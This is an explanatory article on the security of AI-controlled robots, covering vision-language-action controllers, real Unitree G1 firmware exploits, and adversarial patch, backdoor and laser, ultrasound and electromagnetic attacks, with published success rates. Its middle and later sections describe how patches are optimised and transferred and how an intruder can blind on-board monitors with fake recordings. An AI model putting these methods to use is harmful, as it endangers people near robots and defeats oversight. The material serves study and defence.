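# Cybersecurity and interpretability of AI-controlled robots

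## How a learned robot controller works and what can be observed in it

A learned controller is any trained neural network that determines how a robot moves. The most prominent kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes RT-2, a 2023 system, as the turning point for VLAs and says they are becoming the dominant design for general-purpose robots. RT-2's developers trained a model on web images and text to produce robot movements as if they were words.

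Robots with a VLA have the usual computer security problems, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. An attacker can also redirect the robot's arm without access to its computer, by putting something in front of the camera or tampering with the recordings that the network learned from. Older robots mostly lacked this weakness. Defences include familiar measures, such as filters and emergency stops, and methods that rely on interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is computing from the numbers inside it.

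*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses "security" only for protection against deliberate adversaries, while "safety" also covers accidents. A robot that fails to detect an obstacle in bad light has a safety problem. If someone caused the same failure by sticking a pattern on the obstacle, the robot also has a security problem, even though the collision looks the same.

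### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "put the cup in the sink". In the older design, a perception program finds the cup and the sink in the camera image and records their positions, a planning program computes a path for the arm, and a control program turns the path into motor commands. When the cup ends up on the floor, an engineer can check what each program passed to the next and find the wrong number. A VLA has no such handovers. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) write in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that traditional control models are inspectable by construction, but when a VLA fails, engineers have no principled way to learn why, other than watching what it does.

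Formally, a VLA is a conditional probability distribution,

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l),$$

which gives the probability of each possible movement $a_t$ at time $t$, given the observations $o$ up to that time and the instruction $l$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some models use less than the formula allows. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, works from one current image and no earlier ones, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), so it has no way to compare the scene with how it looked a moment ago.

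The network first converts all its inputs into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A vision encoder divides the camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The version of OpenVLA in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) uses 256 patches from each camera view. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller model, designed for cheap hardware, that uses 64 and adds a single token for the readings from the robot's joints. The words of the instruction also become tokens, and all the tokens enter the language model in one sequence. This format does not guarantee that only the instruction can act as an order, because writing on a box in the scene reaches the same layers as the owner's request.

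Each layer of the language model recomputes every token's numbers using the numbers of other tokens, which lets information from the image patches that cover the cup combine with information from the word "cup". These intermediate numbers are the controller's internal activity, also called activations or hidden states. Some part of this activity presumably represents the cup's location, but no programmer labelled it, and finding it takes separate tools such as linear probes (simple classifiers that read one property from internal activity).

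The last part, the action head, turns the final numbers into movement. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the most literal method, in which the model writes out a movement as it would write a seven-word phrase. Each movement consists of seven values: three for the hand's change of position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The developers divided the usual range of each value into 256 bins and assigned the bins to the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. This method is slow, producing roughly six movements a second on a single consumer graphics card.

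SmolVLA and π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, use flow matching instead. In training, the developers mix a demonstrated sequence of movements $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - A$ from the mixture and the camera images. In use, the controller begins with pure noise ($\tau = 0$) and repeatedly steps against the predicted difference, until a usable sequence of movements remains. π0.5 takes ten such steps.

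π0.5 also writes something a person can read. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested it in real homes with commands like "place the dishes in the sink", from which the model first produced a subtask in words, such as "pick up the cup". The movements then depend on the images and on the subtask, and no longer on the original command. That sentence is a convenient thing for a defender to check, although a correct sentence does not guarantee a correct movement.

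The steps after the action head matter just as much for security. π0.5 issues target positions 50 times a second, and simple feedback controllers move each joint towards its target. Black and colleagues added no path planning or collision detection, so if the model outputs a path through a wine glass, no other program in that system would block it. A manufacturer would have good reason to add such a check to a product.

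The four models that recur in the research learned mainly by imitation. Developers show the network recorded demonstrations and adjust its weights until it reproduces the movements in them. The source of the recordings therefore matters for security. Shukor and colleagues trained SmolVLA on 481 datasets that hobbyists and laboratories had shared online. They chose the datasets by robot type, number of recordings, quality and camera coverage, and these criteria would not necessarily catch deliberate tampering.

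### The loop, and why small errors grow

Once the arm has moved, the camera takes a new picture and the controller computes again. Each call to the controller is a policy query, and an attempt at the task, from start to success or time limit, is a rollout. Every picture after the first in a rollout depends on what the arm has already done as well as on the kitchen.

Most newer controllers return a short sequence of movements, called a chunk, at each query. Kim and colleagues used chunks of eight steps on simulated tasks and let the arm finish each one before querying again, which they found improved both speed and success. While the arm finishes a chunk, however, the controller uses no new image. Li and colleagues call this period a visual "blind spot" and point out that an attacker can time an attack to fall inside it. Its length varies a good deal. In the π0.5 experiments of Grant and colleagues,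 a chunk has 50 positions, which at 50 targets a second would take a full second if the robot ran the whole chunk. Developers can instead recompute at every step and blend the overlapping chunks, but Shukor and colleagues note that this means running the network continuously, which small onboard computers may not manage.

Suppose an attacker's pattern on the counter shifts the arm's first movement a centimetre to the left. The next image shows the hand in a position that few of the training demonstrations contain, so the next chunk is a bit less reliable. The pattern is still on the counter and affects this query too. Liu and colleagues describe the sequence as observation error, then action error, then new observation error, and conclude that the size of a change in the image is a poor measure of the danger. They want researchers to measure how far the whole movement strays and the final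 state of the room.

The loop can also help the robot, because each new image gives the controller a chance to correct an error. A good controller recovers from many small disturbances this way. Only full rollouts can show whether an error grows or fades, so experiments that just compare one altered image with one predicted movement provide weaker evidence.

A robot's mistakes can also cause physical harm, such as a burn from spilled coffee, which can't be deleted like a chatbot's bad answer. A safety check that takes a second can finish too late to prevent a collision, and Li and colleagues warn that the delay may itself cause one.

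### Where a defender can look

Most attacks on learned controllers use either adversarial inputs or backdoors. An adversarial input is an image, sound or text that an attacker has altered or placed so that the controller moves wrongly. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular mug. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of backdoored models that completed about 98% of one set of simulated tasks without the trigger and none with it in view. A buyer who tried out such a robot for a week would probably not notice the backdoor.

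A defender can watch the controller's inputs (images, instructions and joint readings), its outputs (movements, and any text such as π0.5's subtasks) and its internal activity. Recording inputs and outputs requires no access to the weights, so a firm that rents its controller from a cloud service can still record every image it sends and every movement it gets back. To read internal activity, the defender needs either a copy of the weights running on a machine they control or a supplier who agrees to expose the activity. Fu and colleagues assume the first case, in which a user has downloaded the model and can read its hidden states at every query but does not retrain it.

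Of the 61 defence studies that Liu and colleagues catalogued up to August 2026, 46 covered the point where the model's output becomes executable movement, 20 covered cameras and other sensors, and only 10 covered reasoning and internal activity (a study can count under several headings). The researchers nonetheless regard internal activity as one of the few places where anyone can inspect an end-to-end VLA before it acts, because there are no longer handovers between separate programs to inspect. Open weights also help attackers, who can use them to calculate which change to an image disturbs the movements most instead of having to experiment.

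Anomaly detection compares current operation with a record of normal operation and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. It can use inputs, outputs or internal activity. Fu and colleagues set their threshold from normal rollouts alone, on the realistic assumption that the defender has no examples of the attack. Interpretability goes further and explains what the internal activity represents. Anomaly detection doesn't need this explanation, since an alarm can work well on hidden states that nobody understands. Such an alarm would show that access to the model's internals is useful, but not whether understanding them adds anything.

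### How to read the numbers

Six invented rollouts are enough to explain four frequently used measures. A monitor gives each rollout a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Rollout | Under attack? | Task completed? | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | 0.2 |
| B | no | yes | 0.3 |
| C | no | no | 0.6 |
| D | yes | yes | 0.4 |
| E | yes | no | 0.7 |
| F | yes | no | 0.9 |

The success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. It is two in three without an attack and one in three with one. If the monitor raises an alarm at any score above 0.5, it detects the attacks in E and F but misses the one in D, so its detection rate is two in three. It also raises an alarm on C, which had no attack, so its false-alarm rate is one in three.

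Raising the threshold to 0.65 would remove the false alarm without missing any more attacks in this example. Because such results depend on the threshold, detectors are also measured by AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The table has nine such pairs, and the attacked rollout scores higher in eight of them (D against C is the exception), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

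In rollout C, the robot failed without being attacked. An operator might still find the alarm useful, but it counts as a false alarm when the aim is to detect attacks. A monitor that recognises failure can therefore look worse at catching attackers than it is, or better if every attack in the test happened to make the robot fail.

False-alarm rates also depend heavily on whether they are measured per query or per rollout. A rollout of 320 steps with eight-step chunks contains 40 policy queries. If a monitor raised a false alarm on 1% of queries, independently, about a third of normal rollouts would contain at least one. Liu and colleagues insist that researchers report false stops and lost task success alongside any reduction in attacks, because a robot that never moves would be secure but could not do its task.

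### LIBERO and the recurring controllers

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that *LIBERO* (2023) introduced for studying how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. VLA researchers generally use four groups of ten tasks. In the Spatial group, the arm always puts a bowl on a plate, but the layout changes. In the Object group, the object changes. In the Goal group, the objects and layout stay the same, but the goal changes. The Long group has tasks with many steps. Each group comes with 500 expert demonstrations on a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm.

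Four controllers appear repeatedly. Kim and colleagues measured the success rates below for the two versions of OpenVLA. The rates for π0.5 and SmolVLA are Grant and colleagues' results, averaged over the four groups. Grant and colleagues trained and tested under their own conditions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Controller | Parameters | How it produces movements | LIBERO success rate |
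|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | one step at a time, as tokens | 76.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | chunks, as continuous values | 97.1% |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | chunks, by flow matching | 89.9% |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | chunks, by flow matching | 67.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA trained with an improved recipe from Kim and colleagues. According to a survey by Li and colleagues, most published attacks and defences target OpenVLA, largely because anyone can download it. The survey lists π0.5 as closed, but Grant and colleagues have since overwritten its internal activity in thousands of rollouts, which requires a working copy of the model.

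High scores on the LIBERO benchmark are weaker evidence of ability than they seem. Li and colleagues report that LIBERO-PRO, a modified version, was created in response to the criticism that the original tests models on nearly the same scenes they trained on and so rewards memorisation. Grant and colleagues describe a controller that reliably put a can of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres, the controller dropped the soup on the floor. They also cite tests in which moving objects slightly cut OpenVLA's success rate to zero on every LIBERO task.

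This weakens security results in two ways. An attack that ruins a rollout may have had no more effect than moving the basket slightly would have, so a fair experiment needs a harmless change of similar size for comparison. And a monitor that learned "normal" from nearly identical scenes will probably raise more false alarms in a real kitchen, where the positions of the cups vary.

Some studies have used physical robots. Grant and colleagues repeated part of their study on a real UR10e arm, and Kim and colleagues had a two-armed robot fold clothes, though they were testing skill, with no attacker involved. But Liu and colleagues find that researchers still evaluate a large fraction of attacks and defences mainly in simulation, where vision, physics, communication delays and emergency stops tend to behave better than they do in reality. A printed pattern that defeats a simulated robot may fail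 against a real one because of glare, odd viewing angles or the camera's automatic exposure.

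## Attacks on the robot's software compared with attacks on its learned controller

Researchers have tried many attacks on learned controllers only in simulation, but they have broken into the ordinary software of real robots several times. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes how he wirelessly took full control of a Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot that weighs about 40 kilograms and costs about $20,000. He exploited the kinds of mistake that programmers have made for decades and didn't need to deceive a neural network.

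### Ordinary flaws in real robots

Laflamme found two ways to get root access, meaning unlimited rights, on the onboard computer that controls the G1 EDU's motors, camera and speaker. Each has a number in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software flaws.

An attacker exploiting CVE-2026-76639 needs access to the local network. They can connect by network cable or through the robot's own Wi-Fi, since the G1 is also a router, as Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists three weaknesses in its entry *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). The robot accepted control messages without a login, and it kept a secret key in a file that every program on it could read. Its chatbot also had a path traversal flaw, which let someone uploading a document choose where on the disk it was saved. Together these weaknesses let an intruder run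 their own commands as root. The upload flaw is in an AI feature, but it doesn't involve the chatbot's language model, and ordinary file-upload software could contain the same mistake.

An attack using CVE-2026-76640 starts over Bluetooth, so the attacker has to be near the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication, because the G1 accepted the first setup messages from any device in range. Later steps required the robot's secret key, which Unitree's cloud service was supposed to protect. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the service checked that the person requesting the key had a valid Unitree account but not that they owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could reach the Wi-Fi setup program, which had a buffer overflow, meaning it could write more data than its reserved memory held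 and overwrite other memory. Exploiting the overflow gave him root access. The two flaws count as independent, but he used the first to get information he needed for the second.

INCIBE rates the severity of the network flaw at 8.7 out of 10 and the Bluetooth flaw at 7.7. The security firm VulnCheck breaks these scores down in two advisories, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* and *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*. The ratings differ only in attack complexity, which is higher for the Bluetooth attack. Both list the effect on systems beyond the robot as "none", so the scores leave out harm to a second robot that the first one attacks or to a person the robot walks into.

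Laflamme showed that a compromised G1 could automatically attack another G1 within Bluetooth range. At GEEKCON, a security event in Shanghai, a hijacked robot also compromised a second one. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, worries about warehouses and campuses where dozens of these robots work close together, but Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room. These demonstrations show that an attack can spread between robots, but they provide little evidence of how far it would spread in a building where some robots are switched off, out of range or running newer software.

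Unitree fixed the cloud service first, adding the missing ownership check in July 2026. This protected all the robots at once and required nothing from their owners. According to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained before the fix.

The flaws in the robot's firmware, its built-in software, took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any released version fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that version 1.5.5.0 was released on 1 September. That version reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked this himself.

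It is also unclear how many robots had the flaws. Laflamme claims access to "any" G1 in Bluetooth range in his title, but the official entries cover only the G1 EDU with firmware up to 1.5.2. Unitree lists the EDU as a separate model from the G1. Xakep reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree models.

Unitree had known about similar problems for a year. In 2025 a team led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches audited the G1 for the security firm Alias Robotics. Anyone in Bluetooth range could gain root access through the Wi-Fi setup, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*, and every G1 shared one built-in encryption key with other Unitree models. The audit also found that the robot sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its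 operator, as Piacente reports in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*. The team warned that an intruder could install an AI hacking agent on the robot and use it to attack the surrounding network. A compromised robot can do damage without moving because it is a computer with a camera and microphones inside someone's building.

Piacente adds that Unitree answered the auditors once and then stopped replying. Paganini reports, however, that Unitree fixed the cloud flaw within about two months and paid Laflamme a reward, and that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal.

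Many robots besides the G1 have security flaws. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, has built an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. In the group's first analysis, summarised by Modern Robotics & A.I., an attacker could exploit 167 of 255 robot-specific flaws over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only half of the 255 had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects. These figures cover only published flaws, and manufacturers may have made fixes that were not recorded. Even so, the figures suggest that many robots stay open to attack well after a flaw is made public.

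### How the two kinds of attack differ

The table compares break-ins like Laflamme's with attacks that deceive a learned controller or tamper with its training.

| | Attack on the robot's software | Attack on its learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the flaw? | In particular programs, settings or keys | In what the network has learned, spread over its weights |
| What access does the attacker need? | A connection to the robot, or to a service that controls it | A place in the robot's view or hearing, or a way into its training data |
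| What traces remain? | Connections, logins and changed files, unless the intruder deletes them | Mostly images, sound and movements, if anyone saved them |
| Does an update remove it? | Usually, once the owner has installed it | Seldom with certainty |
| Does it carry over to other robots? | To robots with the same firmware, keys or cloud service | To robots with the same weights, and less predictably to others |
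| How can testing find it? | By inspecting code and sending programs improper input | By running many rollouts with altered scenes and instructions |

Laflamme could name the programs at fault, and Unitree's engineers could then correct them. But a learned controller can produce a dangerous movement even when the software running its network does every multiplication correctly, because the weights set in training can give the wrong answer for an unusual image. A VLA uses nearly all of its weights to process each image, so an engineer can't look up the one that caused the error.

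The access an attacker needs differs just as much. Breaking into a G1 over Bluetooth requires a radio link and, since July, the right key. A visitor can deceive a controller through its camera just by leaving an object where the robot will see it, though designing a pattern that works may take technical skill beforehand. An attacker can tamper with training data without visiting or connecting to the robot, as long as the developer downloads the attacker's recordings along with everyone else's. This could happen with shared datasets like those used to train SmolVLA.

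After a software break-in, an investigator can look for unfamiliar connections, new files and programs that started at odd times. An intruder with root access can delete records on the robot, so copies on another machine are more trustworthy. Using a printed pattern to fool the learned controller changes no files, so once the attacker removes the pattern, the only evidence may be the camera images, and many operators probably don't store every frame.

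A backdoor alters the model's weights, but the usual check for altered files can miss it. This check computes a checksum, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, and compares it with the number the supplier published. If the attacker tampered with the training data before the supplier released the model, the two numbers match because the released file already contains the backdoor.

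Software updates work well against ordinary flaws because they can fix the flaw without changing the rest of the robot's behavior. When Unitree's cloud service began to check who owned a robot, the robot's walking didn't change. A learned controller can't be corrected this narrowly. The developer can retrain it on images of the pattern used in the attack, but a different pattern may still work. Retraining may also change how the robot moves in unrelated tasks, so the developer would have to test the whole controller again. The developer can instead leave the controller alone and add a separate program that blocks dangerous movements, which limits the harm but doesn't remove the flaw.

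Conventional flaws carry over from one robot to another wherever manufacturers reuse software. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a Bluetooth flaw that affected two Unitree robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The flaw affected all these robots because their firmware derives from the same original code, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). A shared online service can have the same effect. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes how a researcher used the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum to control another that he owned, which was possible because the certificate's permissions were too broad. SharkNinja has since fixed this in the cloud.

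Weaknesses in a learned controller come from its model, so robots of different makes can share them. If two manufacturers build different robots on the same open model, one pattern might disturb both, although differences in cameras and further training could weaken its effect. Two otherwise identical G1s might respond quite differently if their owners had installed different controllers. A list of affected products, such as the one in a CVE entry, would therefore have to name the model and its version as well as the robot. The attacks also spread differently, because a compromised G1 can search for other robots nearby, whereas a sticker on a wall affects only the robots that pass it.

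Finding an ordinary software flaw can be slow, but the result is usually clear. Laflamme worked on the G1 for about three months, partly by taking apart Unitree's phone app, and could then show that specific programs accepted input they should have rejected. Other people can repeat such a test and get the same result, and they can run it again after an update to see whether the fix works.

Testing a learned controller gives a success rate, but even 100 successful rollouts in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, since a robot that fails 3% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of such a streak. This calculation assumes that the tester draws scenes at random, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Extra rollouts won't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger happens to appear in one of them.

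Conventional attacks currently deserve more of a robot owner's attention than attacks on the learned controller. Researchers have demonstrated them on commercially available robots, they give the attacker complete control, and known fixes are often missing or late. For someone with a G1 in a laboratory, installing the newest firmware and keeping the robot off important networks would be more worthwhile than searching the room for suspicious patterns. But the balance could shift as manufacturers fix their software and hand more of the robot's decisions to learned controllers, because an attacker can still place misleading patterns in front of a fully updated robot.

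### How an attacker can combine them

An intruder with root access to the computer that runs a learned controller also has access to the controller. Laflamme writes that an intruder on a G1 could, for example, replace or backdoor its image-recognition networks, interfere with the programs for perception and movement, and disable collision detection. He doesn't claim to have done any of these. The intruder wouldn't have to change the network's weights. They could give the network false camera images, or let it compute the right movement and then alter the numbers sent to the motors.

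From the outside, these cases might look the same as a deceived controller. If a robot starts to drop every red cup, the cause could be a hidden backdoor from training or an intruder who replaced the weights. Retraining the model would be the wrong response to an intruder, who could just replace the weights again. The checksum would show the replacement, because the new file won't match the supplier's number. The owner should copy the file to a separate machine and compute the checksum there, because an intruder with root access can also alter the program that does the check.

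A monitor on the same computer has the same problem. An intruder can switch it off, or leave it running and feed it recordings of normal operation. This is true whether the monitor reads the controller's internal activity or watches the arm, because both kinds of readings come from memory that the intruder controls. A detection method's experimental results therefore hold only while the attacker can't reach the detector.

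Flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, show that human supervision can fail in a similar way. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it and send commands, including the emergency stop, without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker on the network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE's advisory reported no fix. A plan that relies on the operator to step in when the controller misbehaves would not work on such a robot if an attacker had already cut the operator off.

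An attacker who breaks into the robot's computer can also copy the controller's weights, study them elsewhere, and design a pattern for that exact model without needing to return to the computer. If the owner later installs an update that fixes the original vulnerability, the stolen copy remains just as useful unless the update also changes the weights. No published account of the G1 describes anyone doing this, but the possibility is a reason to treat the theft of a model as a security incident even when the robot seems to work normally.

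An attacker can deceive a learned controller without breaking into the robot's software. For example, the owner of a kitchen robot might log in and ask it to put a towel on the rack. The firmware is up to date, the weights match the supplier's checksum and nobody else is connected. But someone has left a printed pattern beside the stove, which causes the robot to put the towel on a hot burner instead. A firewall or virus scanner would not detect the attack.

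This attacker is limited to what the controller can do. A controller that outputs only joint positions can move the arm in any way the hardware and other programs allow, but it can't install a program or reveal a password, however badly a pattern confuses it. The danger grows if the manufacturer also lets the language model that controls the arm change settings, open doors or send messages, because a deceptive sign could then have effects well beyond the arm's reach.

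## Attacks through what the robot sees, hears and is told

Attackers can reach a learned controller through its camera, microphone and instructions, and researchers have studied attacks through the sensors most. In 29 of the 58 attacks that Liu and colleagues catalogued, the attacker first corrupts a raw signal such as an image or a sound.

The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In some experiments the attacker has the controller's weights, while in others the attacker can only send inputs to the controller, or to a similar one, and watch what happens. The word "physical" can mislead, because some researchers use it for patterns that they made with a model trained on real-world recordings but tested in simulation.

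### Patterns in front of the camera

An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern that an attacker has optimised to disturb the controller when the camera sees it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed some of the earliest patches for VLAs and tested them on OpenVLA. Their attacker holds the weights and controls a small part of the image. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the general problem as

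$$\delta^{\star} \in \arg\max_{S(\delta)<\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\big[J(\mathcal{P}(x,\delta,T);\,\pi)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a camera image, $T$ is a random position and angle, and $\mathcal{P}$ pastes the patch $\delta$ into the image at that position and angle. $J$ measures how badly the controller $\pi$ then goes wrong, and $\rho$ limits the patch's area $S(\delta)$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many images and placements, so the attacker gets one pattern that should work in many scenes, as a sticker in a real kitchen would have to.

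The attacks differ mainly in their choice of $J$. Any wrong answer is enough in an attack on an ordinary image classifier, but a shift to the neighbouring one of OpenVLA's 256 bins hardly changes where the arm goes. Wang and colleagues therefore based their objectives on the size and direction of the movement. Their untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes a value towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value. The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) turns the hand away from its proper direction of travel. In the targeted manipulation attack (TMA), attackers choose the value they want the model to output. The researchers chose zero, which reduced the arm's motion along the chosen axis.

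Without a patch, OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the simulated LIBERO tasks. With a UADA patch aimed at the three position values, it completed none of the 500 rollouts in each of the four task groups. With the UPA patch, it completed about 10%. With the targeted patches, it completed between 0% and 32%, depending on the value they attacked. These patches did the least damage when they attacked a rotation that many tasks don't need.

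A patch of random noise only reduced success to about 72%, so the optimisation mattered. The specialised objectives mattered less, since a simpler patch that just pushed the model away from the correct answer also made more than 99% of rollouts fail. UADA did cause larger errors. On one position value, they averaged 21% of the largest possible error, compared with 14% for the simpler patch. The success rate doesn't measure the size of errors, although a robot that swings its arm wildly is more dangerous than one that narrowly misses the cup.

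The attack was weaker on a real robot. Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials of three kinds of task on a UR10e arm watched by a fixed webcam, and the attack succeeded in just over 43% of them. They give no figure for a random pattern on the same arm, so some of the counted successes could be ordinary failures.

This comparison matters because even a meaningless pattern can make a robot fail much more often. In simulated tests in *VLAGuard* (2026), a random patch raised the failure rate of OpenVLA from 23.2% to 49.5% and of the stronger OpenVLA-OFT from 3.2% to 19.7%. Optimised patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 100%, so optimisation had an effect beyond that of a random patch.

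It isn't clear why a small pattern should outweigh the rest of the picture. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. They suspect that models trained on a few robots and camera angles come to rely on the arm's appearance, so a false joint misleads them. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) provides some support for this. Adding a second robot arm to the scene reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 1% and 7% on the LIBERO groups, and that of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to between 25% and 61%. But a second arm might disturb a controller simply because it is large and unfamiliar.

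### Patches that carry over to other models

If a robot runs the public version of OpenVLA unchanged, an attacker can easily get the weights. But if a company trains the model further on private data, the attacker doesn't have the exact weights. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) describes early tests in which patches worked better the more the attacker knew about the model. Lu, Yu and colleagues tried to make patches that depend less on this knowledge. Their attacker uses a public OpenVLA model as a stand-in and doesn't have the target model's weights, training data or settings.

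Their patch disturbs the stand-in's visual features, which are the numbers that the vision encoder passes to the language model. The researchers found that a linear map $A$ roughly converts the stand-in's features into the victim's, and they derived the bound

$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2 - \varepsilon .$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the shift that the patch causes in the stand-in's features, and $\Delta g$ is the shift in the victim's. The term $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which the map can scale a shift, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from treating the relation as linear. If $\varepsilon$ is small, a large shift in the stand-in's features guarantees some shift in the victim's. This guarantee is rather weak in practice. A linear map explained only about 65% of the variation in the victim's features, so $\varepsilon$ may be large. Even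 if the victim's features shift, the robot may still move correctly.

The simulated rollouts are better evidence. One test used an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four LIBERO groups. The patch reduced its success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%, while patches built with Wang and colleagues' objectives reduced it to between 41% and 69%.

The researchers also attacked four OpenVLA-OFT models that had each been trained on a single group, and the average success rate fell from 97% to 43.5%. The Long model dropped to 3%, while the other three stayed between 43% and 66%. The stand-in's training had also covered the Long group, and four of the six older patches also cut the Long model's success rate to 3% or 4%. Shared training data therefore probably explains much of that model's drop.

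The researchers made another version of the patch using an OpenVLA model trained on real-world recordings. With this patch, the success rate was about 40% for the multi-group victim and 61.5% for the single-group victims. The researchers call this setting "physical", but the victims still ran in the LIBERO simulator.

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained OpenVLA, so all these victim models are closely related to the stand-in. Lu, Yu and colleagues describe π0, which has a different language model and training data, as a much harder target, though they report that their patch strengthens attacks on it too. Some attacks written for OpenVLA's bins can't be applied directly to π0, because it produces movements by flow matching. But patches can still work against π0. In the same tests as the second robot arm, a patch called VLA-Hijack left it with success rates between 8% and 40%.

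Lu, Yu and colleagues optimised their patch to disturb visual features and to draw the language model's attention to the patch and away from the objects in the task. Leaving out the attention part of the objective hardly weakened the attack, as the attacked models' success rate rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%. Leaving out the disturbance of visual features raised it to about 86%. A defender who looked inside the network only for unusual attention might therefore miss an effective patch.

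### Lasers, ultrasound and electromagnetic interference

A patch has to stay in view, where someone may notice it. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who disturb the sensor itself and can switch the attack on and off. They know nothing about the model and have no access to the robot's computer, but they need to aim a laser, projector, ultrasonic speaker or source of electromagnetic interference at the robot.

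Six of the eight attacks affect the camera. A laser can blind it or add coloured stripes to the image, and a projector can add false shapes. Electromagnetic interference with the connection that carries the image can also cause stripes, or join parts of different frames together. If the camera has image stabilisation, ultrasound can shake its motion sensor, so that the camera corrects for a movement that never happened and blurs the picture. The other two attacks drown out the user's voice or add a false command to it, using signals that people can't hear.

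The researchers simulated all eight attacks in LIBERO, then used real equipment to attack a Franka arm that picked up and placed blocks. The table shows their results for two of the four controllers. The simulated figures are averages over the four task groups, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting. The figures for the real arm are successes in ten trials.

| Attack | OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | OpenVLA-OFT, real | π0, simulated | π0, real |
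|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8/10 | 94% | 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 48% | 0/10 | 53% | 0/10 |
| Projected image | 93% | 1/10 | 91% | 1/10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 96% | 0/10 | 93% | 6/10 |
| Joined frames | 66% | 0/10 | 76% | 0/10 |
| Laser stripes | 83% | 0/10 | 76% | 3/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 45% | 0/10 | 61% | 1/10 |
| Voice drowned out | 62% | 7/10 | 18% | 0/10 |
| False voice command | 2% | 0/10 | 78% | 9/10 |

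For several of the camera attacks, the simulated and physical results seem too different to support Lu, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that they agree closely. A projected image barely affected either controller in simulation, but on the real arm each controller succeeded in only one of ten trials. Even with so few trials, the gap is too wide to be chance. The real controllers may have been more fragile because they had learned a single task from an hour of demonstrations, or the real interference may have been stronger than the simulated interference. Wang and colleagues' patches became less effective outside simulation, whereas most of these camera attacks became more effective, so a simulation can overestimate or underestimate an attack's effect.

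The failures on the real arm included dropping objects, colliding with things, grasping the wrong object and moving erratically. Some of these could cause much more harm than others, but they all lower the success rate equally.

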